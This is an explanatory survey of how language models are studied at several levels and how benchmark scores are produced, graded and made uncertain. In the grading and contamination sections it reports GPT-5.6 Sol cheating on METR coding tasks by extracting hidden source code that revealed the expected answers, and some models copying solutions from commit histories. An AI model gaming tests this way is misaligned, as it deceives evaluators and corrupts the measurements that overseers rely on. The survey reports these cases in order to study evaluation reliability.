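# Analysing language models at multiple levels: task scores, behaviour, components and scaling laws

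## The four levels and what it means to check one against another

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on large amounts of text sets the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, called parameters or weights. No programmer writes the rules the network ends up following, so researchers have to work out afterwards what it does and how. Some grade a model on exams. Others vary a question slightly and record how the answer changes, trace the arithmetic inside the network, or compare hundreds of models of different sizes to look for a trend. Each approach has its own literature and standards for a good result, and a finding from one may not hold up when checked against another.

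### How a language model works

*Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of over 250 studies, describes the standard design. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "preposterous" might become three tokens. At each position in the text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary (usually 30,000 to 250,000 tokens) a probability of coming next. During training, an optimisation procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. To generate text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

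The loss measures how well the predictions match real text. For a text of T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens),

the average surprise per token. Suppose a model gave the three tokens that really came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The surprises are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the loss is 2 bits per token, or about 1.39 nats with natural logarithms. Lower is better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, which researchers count in FLOPs (floating-point operations). A common approximation is six operations per parameter per training token, so a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

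Most language models have an architecture called the transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, usually between 10 and 100. Every layer has two main parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a plain feedforward network). Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a "query", a "key" and a "value", compares the query with the keys at earlier positions, and mixes in the values from the positions that match well. A head can thus bring a name from the start of a paragraph to the place where the model has to produce it again. The MLP then works on each position separately. It contains many units, which are active for certain patterns in the vector and add something to the vector when active. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position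 into probabilities for the next token.

Developers usually then train the finished predictor on examples of good answers and on human preferences to produce a chat assistant. A model can also get better at a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

### Four levels of description

A benchmark for counting the letters in a list is a fixed set of questions with a rule for grading the answers. A task score is one number that summarises the grades. "The model gets 57% on letter counting" is a statement at the level of task scores.

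Behaviour covers single inputs (called items when they are part of a benchmark) and the regularities in how outputs depend on them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from earlier work by McCoy and colleagues. GPT-4 counted correctly 97% of the time when the right answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often. On a test with equal numbers of lists of each length, the two figures average to the 57% above.

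Components are the heads, MLP units or learned features inside the network. Learned features are patterns of activity that researchers can name. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) work through the hypothesis that the network's middle MLP layers store facts, so that "France" in "The capital of France is" retrieves attributes such as Paris.

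The remaining level consists of regularities across many models. A scaling law, for instance, is a fitted formula that relates a model's size, data or compute to its loss or performance. Fitting such a formula requires more than one model. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) tests the methods researchers use to obtain these laws, drawing on 4,524 language-model checkpoints (saved copies from training runs).

Knowing about a model at one level does not necessarily make it predictable at another. Chang and Bergen note that models of a given size and architecture have relatively consistent scores on broad benchmarks, but their responses to specific inputs are less consistent. Someone who knows a model's size can guess its score fairly well and still have little idea how it will answer a particular question.

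### The Newformer

The layered picture draws heavily on an argument by Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023). They ask how researchers should study the Newformer, a hypothetical new kind of model released by an industry laboratory. It has no attention, and some of its parts are not differentiable, so the usual mathematics of training does not apply to them. It beats every transformer on the vast majority of benchmarks. No laboratory can afford to train it again, and scaled-down copies do not match its performance or show its interesting behaviours.

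Benchmarks show that the Newformer performs better, but little else, and methods for analysing attention cannot be applied to it. The argument is that researchers must instead ask which behaviours it shares with older models. They could check whether it also repeats phrases more often than its training text did, whether it needs fewer examples in the prompt, and whether it also tends to copy the input exactly when it paraphrases. The answers would suggest which internal mechanisms to look for.

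Holtzman and colleagues arrange the objects of study in a hierarchy of benchmarks, skills, behaviours, learned structures and elements, and use copying as their running example. In it, a researcher notices that transformers score well on summarisation, reads the summaries, and finds that the models correctly reuse names they have never seen before. The researcher then looks inside the network and finds attention heads that do the copying.

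| Layer of the hierarchy | In the copying example | Level of description |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Score on GEM, a set of text-generation tests | Task scores |
| Skill | Summarising | Task scores, over a group of related tests |
| Behaviour | Reusing new names from the input | Behaviour |
| Learned structure | Copying heads | Components |
| Element | The basic parts of the network that support those heads | Components |

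This hierarchy has no layer for regularities across many models. The thought experiment rules them out because a scaling law needs a series of comparable models, and nobody can build such a series for the Newformer.

One argument is that researchers should find out what models do before asking how and why they do it. One reason is that benchmarks are too coarse. People discovered that putting "TL;DR" after an article makes GPT-2 write a summary by reading its outputs, and could not have discovered it from benchmark scores. Scores can even reward mistakes, as when standard metrics gave image-captioning systems credit for describing objects that were not in the picture, because the invented captions matched the wording of the reference captions better. Another reason is that researchers who study a model's internals without a behaviour to explain may try to fix something that isn't a problem.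 Many researchers noticed that the vectors inside large language models are unevenly spread over the available directions and tried to correct this as a defect, but later work suggests that the unevenness may do no harm and may even help.

I would not take the slogan as a strict order of work. In the copying example, researchers moved in both directions between outputs and components. Studying copying heads led them to induction heads, which led them back to a more general kind of copying in the outputs.

 

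Vilas and colleagues report that the same dispute arose in cognitive neuroscience. Advocates of starting from the brain objected that everyday words for behaviour are older than neuroscience and may not correspond to any particular mechanism, while large bottom-up efforts to map the brain achieved less than promised. Vilas and colleagues recommend pursuing both approaches at once and letting each constrain the other.

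The Newformer argument also makes a testable claim that methods for studying internals transfer poorly to new architectures. Researchers who had learned to visualise the gates of older recurrent networks could not use that skill on transformers, which have none. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three kinds of transformer technique on two newer recurrent architectures, Mamba and RWKV: steering outputs, reading off predictions midway through the network, and recovering knowledge from models fine-tuned to give false answers. Most of them worked, but none depends on attention heads, so the result does not address the worry about head-by-head circuits. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models' internal representations on a similarity index and found scores of 0.875 before the point of decision and 0.274 after it.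 The paper infers that findings about the processing of input should carry over between models, but that findings about late reasoning circuits probably will not.

Behaviour does seem to carry over from one model to another, at least in small models. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained a transformer, a Mamba and an RWKV model on the same text in the same order, with six random seeds each. From step 80 onwards, the probabilities these models gave to words correlated at 0.93 or higher, across architectures as well as seeds. The models had at most 169 million parameters and trained for only 4,000 steps. The test was word prediction in ordinary sentences, which is quite different from writing a summary.

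### Marr's levels and the cash register

In this field, "levels" often refers instead to the three that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for analysing any system that processes information. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level concerns which representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level concerns what physically carries them out. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains these using Marr's example of a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. Its algorithm might work on decimal digits, carrying whenever a column exceeds nine, or on binary digits. Gears or silicon can implement either algorithm.

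Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models. At the computational level, they reason from the training objective that a system built to predict text should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even where probability ought to be irrelevant. The counting errors fit this prediction. So does a test in which GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. At the algorithmic level, they infer representations from patterns of error and judgements of similarity. The implementation level consists of artificial neurons and circuits. Vilas and colleagues add a level of "primitives", the building blocks of a network's algorithms. In factual recall, for example, the problem is to complete a triple such as (France, capital, ?). The proposed algorithm boosts the attributes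 associated with the subject and with the relation, combines them and picks the largest. The primitive is a key-value lookup, implemented by MLP or attention layers.

The four levels of description separate kinds of measurement, whereas Marr's levels separate kinds of question. With the cash register, an inspector could ring up a thousand purchases and report the share of correct totals (a task score), study individual sums (behaviour), open the case and jam a gear (components), or compare forty registers of different sizes (scaling). Each of these measurements can help answer more than one of Marr's questions. For example, if a faulty register drops every carry, a decimal machine shows 91 for 89 + 12, since 9 + 2 leaves 1 and 8 + 1 makes 9, while a binary machine shows 85. The inspector can therefore work out from one wrong total whether the register's algorithm adds in decimal or binary,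 without opening the case. Similarly, in work on language models, Ku and colleagues use behavioural data for both the computational and the algorithmic level.

The borders between Marr's levels are also less firm than the cash register example suggests. In *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, Angelou (2025) calls the scheme a leaky abstraction when applied to language models, since anyone using it has to argue for where one level ends and the next begins. Ku and colleagues, for example, put circuits at the implementation level, while Angelou's abridged dissertation chapter of the same title puts them at the algorithmic level and reserves implementation for hardware such as processors and memory chips. Angelou also tentatively places scaling laws at the computational level. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation.

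Sorting by measurement avoids much of this, because a paper's methods section usually shows whether its evidence is a graded total, a set of single outputs, a recording from inside the network or a comparison of many models. It doesn't avoid all of it, because loss is both an average over one model's outputs, much like a score, and the quantity that most scaling laws predict. Researchers who study components also still have to choose a neuron, a head or a direction in activation space as their unit, and defend that choice.

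### Three forms of cross-level check

A cross-level check uses a finding at one level to make a prediction that can be tested, and can fail, at another. Similarly, for Marr's levels, He and colleagues argue that accounts at different levels should be consistent and that an inconsistency calls for further investigation. Checks that use measurements take three forms.

The simplest check is to add up the results on individual items. A score is an average over items, so an account of the items has to reproduce it. If a share w of the lists in a counting test have 30 letters and the rest have 29, the GPT-4 figures imply a score of 0.97w + 0.17(1 − w). The same model would therefore score 57% with an even split, 81% when four lists in five have 30 letters, and 33% when only one in five does. A score of 60% on the test with a predicted score of 81% would count against the account.

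A predicting check uses measurements at one level to forecast unseen results at another. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that a few unobserved abilities drive performance across benchmarks and grow predictably with a model's observable features, allowing for differences between model families. Fitting this framework to the scores of hundreds of models on a public leaderboard makes it possible to compute an interval for an untested model's score. If the true scores fall outside such intervals much more often than they should, the forecast has failed. Success is harder to interpret, because a forecast can be right even if the supposed abilities aren't real, as long as the old and new models are similar in the relevant ways.

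Intervening goes further: the researcher changes a component and observes how behaviour changes. Ablation removes or neutralises the component. Activation patching replaces its activity on one input with its activity on another. To test whether a certain MLP layer carries the identity of the country, a researcher can run the model on "The capital of France is" and save the layer's activity at the word "France". The researcher then runs it on "The capital of Italy is", pastes the saved activity in at "Italy", and checks whether the probability moves from Rome towards Paris. Ku and colleagues stress that a correlation between internal activity and a piece of information cannot show that the network uses that information, so intervention is necessary. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) points out that changing a prompt is also a causal intervention. On its own, though, a prompt change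 only shows how outputs depend on inputs, not which component was responsible.

A check can fail because the original finding is wrong, because the assumed link between the levels is wrong, or because one of the measurements is poor. It can be hard to tell which, as in a case that Vilas and colleagues discuss from work by Hase and colleagues. Researchers had located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model. Finding the location did not lead to effective editing, although one would expect changing those layers to be the way to change the fact. The information may never have been there. Vilas and colleagues suspect instead that the location was right and that researchers had misdescribed what the layers do with the information, which would make the link the faulty part. Poor measurement is also a possible explanation in this area, since a model can fail to produce a fact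 either because it never learned it or only because the prompt was badly worded.

Each doubt calls for a different check. A doubtful finding needs a repeat at its own level, with new inputs or another random seed. A doubtful measurement needs a second instrument, such as several wordings of the same question. A doubtful link needs a more demanding check called severe testing, which Vilas and colleagues take from the philosophy of statistics. It means asking how likely the method would be to reveal that a mechanism is absent, if it were absent. Researchers can find out by applying the method to a system whose design is already known, or by comparing its results with those from an untrained network. If the method identifies a fact-storing layer in a network that has learned no facts, then identifying one in the trained network is very weak evidence that the layer stores facts.

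## Task scores: what a benchmark number measures

Anyone who uses a task score in a cross-level check needs to know how it was produced. The score depends on the test items, the prompt wording, the generation settings, the software around the model, and how the outputs are graded and the grades averaged. Changing any of these can change the score even when the model's weights stay the same.

### Items, prompts and sampling

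Benchmark authors often reuse existing questions. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks. Reused questions keep the quirks of their source. The AIME mathematics competition bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and a model's score on them would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

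The effect of prompt wording on a score varies a lot between tests. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tried four wordings on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and got accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. Earlier work that Messing cites found a spread of 76 points from formatting alone.

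Scores also vary because models pick tokens with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing scores, points out that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick the most likely token, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against using this to reduce the variation because it can change the score itself. For example, if a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across a set of true/false questions, it scores 67% on average with ordinary sampling. At temperature zero it scores 75%, because it gets every question right where that probability is above 1/2, which is three-quarters of them.

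### The harness: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Many current benchmarks require a model to act over many steps. To do this, the model needs a harness (or scaffold), the software that passes it each new observation, carries out its actions and determines how much of its earlier work it can still see. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score compares the number of actions the player takes with a human baseline.

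In September 2026 the foundation behind the benchmark published two sets of results for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the same semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores by reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
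| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises the history when it grows too long, which OpenAI calls compaction. The best scores with the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from different effort settings. When the effort setting is the same, the gap is 36 points at max and 45 points at high.

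OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and switching on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

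OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its products use. This makes sense for customers who want to know how the product will perform, though OpenAI also has an interest in the higher number. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness for comparing providers because it gives every model the same minimal interface, and will report scores from both setups. Comparisons are misleading when they mix the two. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how that figure then spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a Standard harness score, including in TNW's own coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

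Hardware may also affect scores, at least on coding tests, so CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents the machines used. CAIS also checked its scaffold by reproducing figures that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

### Grading: cheating, faulty tests and model judges

A grading rule has to cover unwanted cases, such as cheating. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reports a "50% time horizon". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

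METR normally marks attempts where the model cheated as failures, which gives this model a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. None of the three rules isolates the model's ability. Marking a cheating attempt as a failure can understate what the model can do, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Marking it as a success gives the model credit for work it skipped. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

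Coding benchmarks use automatic tests to grade solutions, and the tests can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model sees the problem description and the code, and passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers examined the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three separate bugs, but the description mentions only one.

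The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them from the description alone, a model without inside knowledge would score at most 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement may have been unattainable.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Investigator agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken", which also includes tasks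 whose tests let incomplete solutions pass.

The best pass rate on those 731 tasks had reached 80.3%. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would still need about 14 points from broken ones to match that rate. Lenient tests could account for up to 9.4 of those points, since the engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks. At least 5 points must then come from tasks with other faults, which a model can pass only by guessing an unstated requirement or having already learned it.

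Open-ended answers have no test suite, so benchmarks often use another language model to judge them. On MT-Bench, which uses such judges, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes over 94% of the variance in a model's score, under default settings, to how harsh or lenient the judge is. Averaging over many questions evens out differences between questions, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a single judge's leniency. A judge that is equally harsh on every model doesn't change how they rank, but disagreement between judges over particular answers can. On a safety benchmark with three judges, Messing found that such disagreement accounted for 16.7% of the variance, in addition to the 43.8% from overall differences between the judges.

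The last step, averaging the results, also involves a choice. Suppose a model gets 90% of 900 history questions and 50% of 100 physics questions right. It scores 86% if every question counts equally and 70% if each subject counts equally. On ARC-AGI-3, where people can solve every game, OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public set, because the metric gives higher scores for using fewer actions.

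### Sampling error

Even with all these choices fixed, a score rests on a limited number of items. The usual way to treat this is to regard the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions and ask how much the score would vary from one draw to another. For items marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n independent items is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

A model that scores 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 points, and a 95% interval of roughly 76.5% to 83.5%. A second model that scores 83% has a standard error of 1.7 points. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points. The 95% interval for the 3-point gap is about −2 to +8, so the data do not establish that the second model is better; that would take a gap of about 5 points. Comparing the models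 item by item can detect smaller differences, but it requires their individual answers. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results.

Part of this error comes from the choice of questions and part from the randomness of the answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. Asking each question K times and averaging reduces only the second:

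Var(score) = (variance between questions + variance within questions/K)/n.

Miller considers a case where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6. With 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points for one answer per question and 1.6 for four, and more answers per question cannot reduce it below 1.3. An analyst who treated the 2,000 answers as independent items would get 1.1, which is too small. Someone who cares only about these 500 questions can ignore the variance between questions, but most readers of a benchmark score want to know about the wider skill.

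Related questions cause the same problem as repeated answers. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. Clustered standard errors account for this by adding a term for how much the scores within a group vary together. In Miller's analysis of real results from Anthropic's models, this adjustment raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points for DROP, and from 0.86 to 1.62 for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

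More items do nothing about error from the prompt or the judge. In simplified form, Messing's model of the variance is

Var(score) ≈ σ²(items)/N + σ²(prompts)/V + σ²(judges)/M,

for N items, V prompt wordings and M judges. Suppose scores vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a benchmark uses a single wording and an answer key. With 500 items and a score of 80%, the total error is about 2.1 points, close to the 1.8 that the simple formula gives. With 50,000 items the simple formula gives 0.2 points and the total is still 1.0. In Messing's tests on safety and political ideology, the corrected standard errors were two to three times the naive ones.

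Scores also vary from one saved checkpoint to the next, which affects developers who compare models during training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of the scores over the last few checkpoints of a training run, also divided by the mean. If comparable models score between 40% and 60% with a mean of 50%, the signal is 0.4. If the final checkpoints of one run have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the noise is 0.02 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20.

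Using this ratio, they found that 16 of MMLU's subject tests separate models more reliably than the full set does. Some subjects seem to have low ratios because they are bad tests. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, half were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. However, a test could have a high ratio without measuring the subject in its title, for example if it separated models by how well they follow formatting instructions.

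### Construct validity

Bean and colleagues define a benchmark's construct validity as the degree to which its score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe a trait such as extraversion directly and have to justify using a questionnaire to measure it. In their 2025 review, 78.2% of benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of benchmarks offered any evidence that the test measured what it was meant to measure. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many benchmarks from industry laboratories, and reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately.

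GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, shows how claims about a benchmark can go beyond what it measures. It was introduced as a probe of informal reasoning, but solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a wrong answer could come from a failure in any of the three. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school mathematics but are more cautious about calling it a measure of "logical reasoning". They suggest testing the component skills separately, which would show whether a model failed at reasoning or arithmetic.

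One way to check validity is to see whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same ability agree. This agreement is weaker evidence for language models than for people. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that model size predicts performance so strongly that the abilities researchers extract from a table of scores are often stand-ins for size. Two benchmarks can therefore agree because large models do well on both.

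As well as testing models, ARC-AGI-3 tested ARC Prize's prediction that they would still need more actions than people, even in games they could solve. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls the results meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the world.

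### Contamination

A model may also have seen the items, or their answers, during training. This is called contamination, and it threatens validity because a model gets the same score whether it recalls a solution or works one out. OpenAI tested for contamination in SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task, varying the prompts to draw out details the models should not have been able to produce. All three reproduced specifics of some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini produced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers.

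This is strong evidence of exposure, since a model can't work out line numbers by reasoning, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised the score. One way to estimate that is to write new questions of the same kind and see how far scores fall. Bean and colleagues cite work that did this for GSM8K and found significant drops. They add that a benchmark can become less informative even without a leak, because developers keep the techniques that happen to raise its score.

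Keeping benchmark items private helps keep them out of training data, but models can still find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

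### What a score can support

The safest use of a score is to rank models that took the same test under the same conditions, when the gap between them is larger than the error. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the Standard harness meets these conditions. The ranking applies to those test items and that harness, and extending it to "reasoning" or "software engineering" requires separate evidence that the test measures those abilities.

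A score is much less useful for predicting where a model will fail. Two models that score 80% on the same 500 items each fail 100 of them, but they could fail the same 100 or two entirely different sets. A buyer whose work resembles one group of items could therefore find one model excellent and the other useless.

A score also doesn't show why a model succeeded. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description didn't specify. The solution counted as a pass like any other. OpenAI found the likely explanation in the model's written reasoning, where GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

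## Behaviour on individual inputs

Researchers have to look at individual answers to find out where a model fails. A collection of answers becomes a finding only when someone can state a rule that predicts some feature of the answer from the input, and the rule also works on inputs nobody has tried.

### What counts as a behaviour

Holtzman and colleagues define this idea formally. They treat a model as a function M that takes an input x and some randomness and returns an output. A behaviour is a second function, B, that takes the same input but returns only a feature of that output. One of their examples is the repetition loop, in which a model repeats a phrase endlessly. Here B(x) is a yes-or-no prediction of whether the prompt x will lead to a loop.

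A behaviour explains a model to the extent that knowing B(x) reduces uncertainty about the output. Mutual information measures the reduction:

I(M; B) = H(M) − H(M | B).

H(M) is the entropy of the outputs, the average number of bits it takes to record one. H(M | B) is the entropy that remains for someone who already knows B(x).

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 prompts lead to loops. The uncertainty about whether a given prompt leads to a loop is then 0.72 bits. A researcher proposes that prompts lead to loops when they already contain the same phrase three times. Of the 200 prompts that meet this condition, 160 lead to loops, as do 40 of the other 800. The uncertainty is still 0.72 bits in the first group, because an 80% chance of looping is as uncertain as a 20% chance, but it falls to 0.29 bits in the second. The weighted average is 0.37 bits, so knowing whether a prompt meets the condition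 reduces the uncertainty by 0.35 bits, about half of the original amount.

Information alone is a poor criterion. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, the most informative behaviour is a copy of the model, which explains nothing. Holtzman and colleagues therefore look for the B that minimises

length of B + α · H(M | B),

where the length is the number of bits needed to write the rule down, and α is larger when the rule has to cover many outputs. Take only the uncertainty about looping and set α to 1,000. Having no rule costs 722 bits. A table with a yes or no for each prompt leaves no uncertainty but takes 1,000 bits to write. If the researcher's rule takes 100 bits, its total is 474, and it wins.

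The outcome depends on which prompts go into the calculation. The same rule gives no information about short factual questions that never cause loops. At the other extreme, Holtzman and colleagues treat all possible inputs as equally likely. Most of these are gibberish, so rules that refer to features of human language may not help. The length of a rule also depends on the code used to write it. The definition is therefore more useful as a standard for judging proposed rules than as something to compute.

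### Controlled variants

One way to find a rule is to change one property of the input and keep everything else fixed. The counting errors described earlier come from such a test in *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which varied how common the correct answer is in ordinary text.

The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), explains why this should matter. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

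P(input | output) × P(output).

In a counting task, the first factor should be zero for every number except the right one, which would make the second factor irrelevant, but a network is unlikely to estimate the first factor perfectly. Suppose that for a list of 29 letters the estimates are 0.5 for 29 and 0.3 for 30, and that 30 is ten times as common in text. The products are then in the ratio 0.5 to 3, so the model answers 30. With more accurate estimates of 0.99 and 0.01, the ratio is 0.99 to 0.1, and the model answers 29. A more capable model should therefore make fewer of these errors, but the remaining errors should still favour more common numbers.

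McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to count the items in lists of letters and lists of words, with 30 examples of every length from 1 to 100. GPT-4 answered correctly for 29 of the 30 lists with 30 letters (97%), but for only 5 of the 30 lists with 29 letters (17%). That gap is far too large to be sampling error, but results for two list lengths can't establish a rule. Across all lengths, GPT-4's accuracy at counting letters had a rank correlation of 0.88 with how often the number appears in a web corpus and 0.76 with the size of the number. Large numbers are also rare, so the effects of frequency and size are hard to separate.

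A second test therefore controlled for size. It took numbers at least twice as common as the two numbers on each side, and compared accuracy on each with accuracy on its four neighbours, whose average is the number itself. Accuracy was still much higher on the common numbers, so size does not explain the difference. But the most common numbers are mainly multiples of ten, so the test does not show whether the models do better on these numbers because they are common or because they are round.

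Shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, provide a cleaner control. With a shift of 13, encoding and decoding are the same operation, because two shifts of 13 bring each of the 26 letters back to itself. Yet with high-probability sentences, GPT-4 decoded 51% correctly and encoded only 21%. The letter mapping is identical, so the difference must come from the input and output text, since decoding turns gibberish into English and encoding does the reverse.

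GPT-4's decoding errors also favoured likely text. It decoded a sentence about names that were "chanted" for security reasons as one about names that were "changed". When it largely failed to decode a message, it sometimes produced a famous quotation, such as Hamlet's "To be or not to be". McCoy and colleagues also varied how common the task was. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the three cipher shifts that occur most often online (1, 3 and 13) and under 3% on all the others.

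Some task variants do not isolate the factor they are meant to test. In one task, models had to swap each article with the word before it. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 2% when the correct answer was improbable text to 83% when it was probable. But moving a few articles hardly changes a sentence, so a probable output nearly always comes from a probable input. McCoy and colleagues could not confidently separate the effects of input and output probability in the main experiment and needed further tests to argue that output probability mattered more.

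### Reasoning models

GPT-4 and the other models in these tests usually answered straight away. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated several of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). On shift ciphers, its accuracy was 92% for the most probable sentences and 47% for the least probable. Both figures are much higher than GPT-4's 51% and 13%, but the gap between them is about as large as GPT-4's.

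o1 still did better on a common task than on a rare one when the tasks were made harder. On easier versions, it seemed to do about as well on rare tasks as on common ones. For example, it scored close to 100% at sorting words into both alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, which left no room for a difference. When every word in the list began with "i", so that the model had to compare later letters, it did substantially better on alphabetical order.

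The length of the hidden chain of thought is a second measure of difficulty, and it can reveal differences that accuracy does not. When o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words, it scored 100%. It scored 99.9% with the second letters, but used far more tokens.

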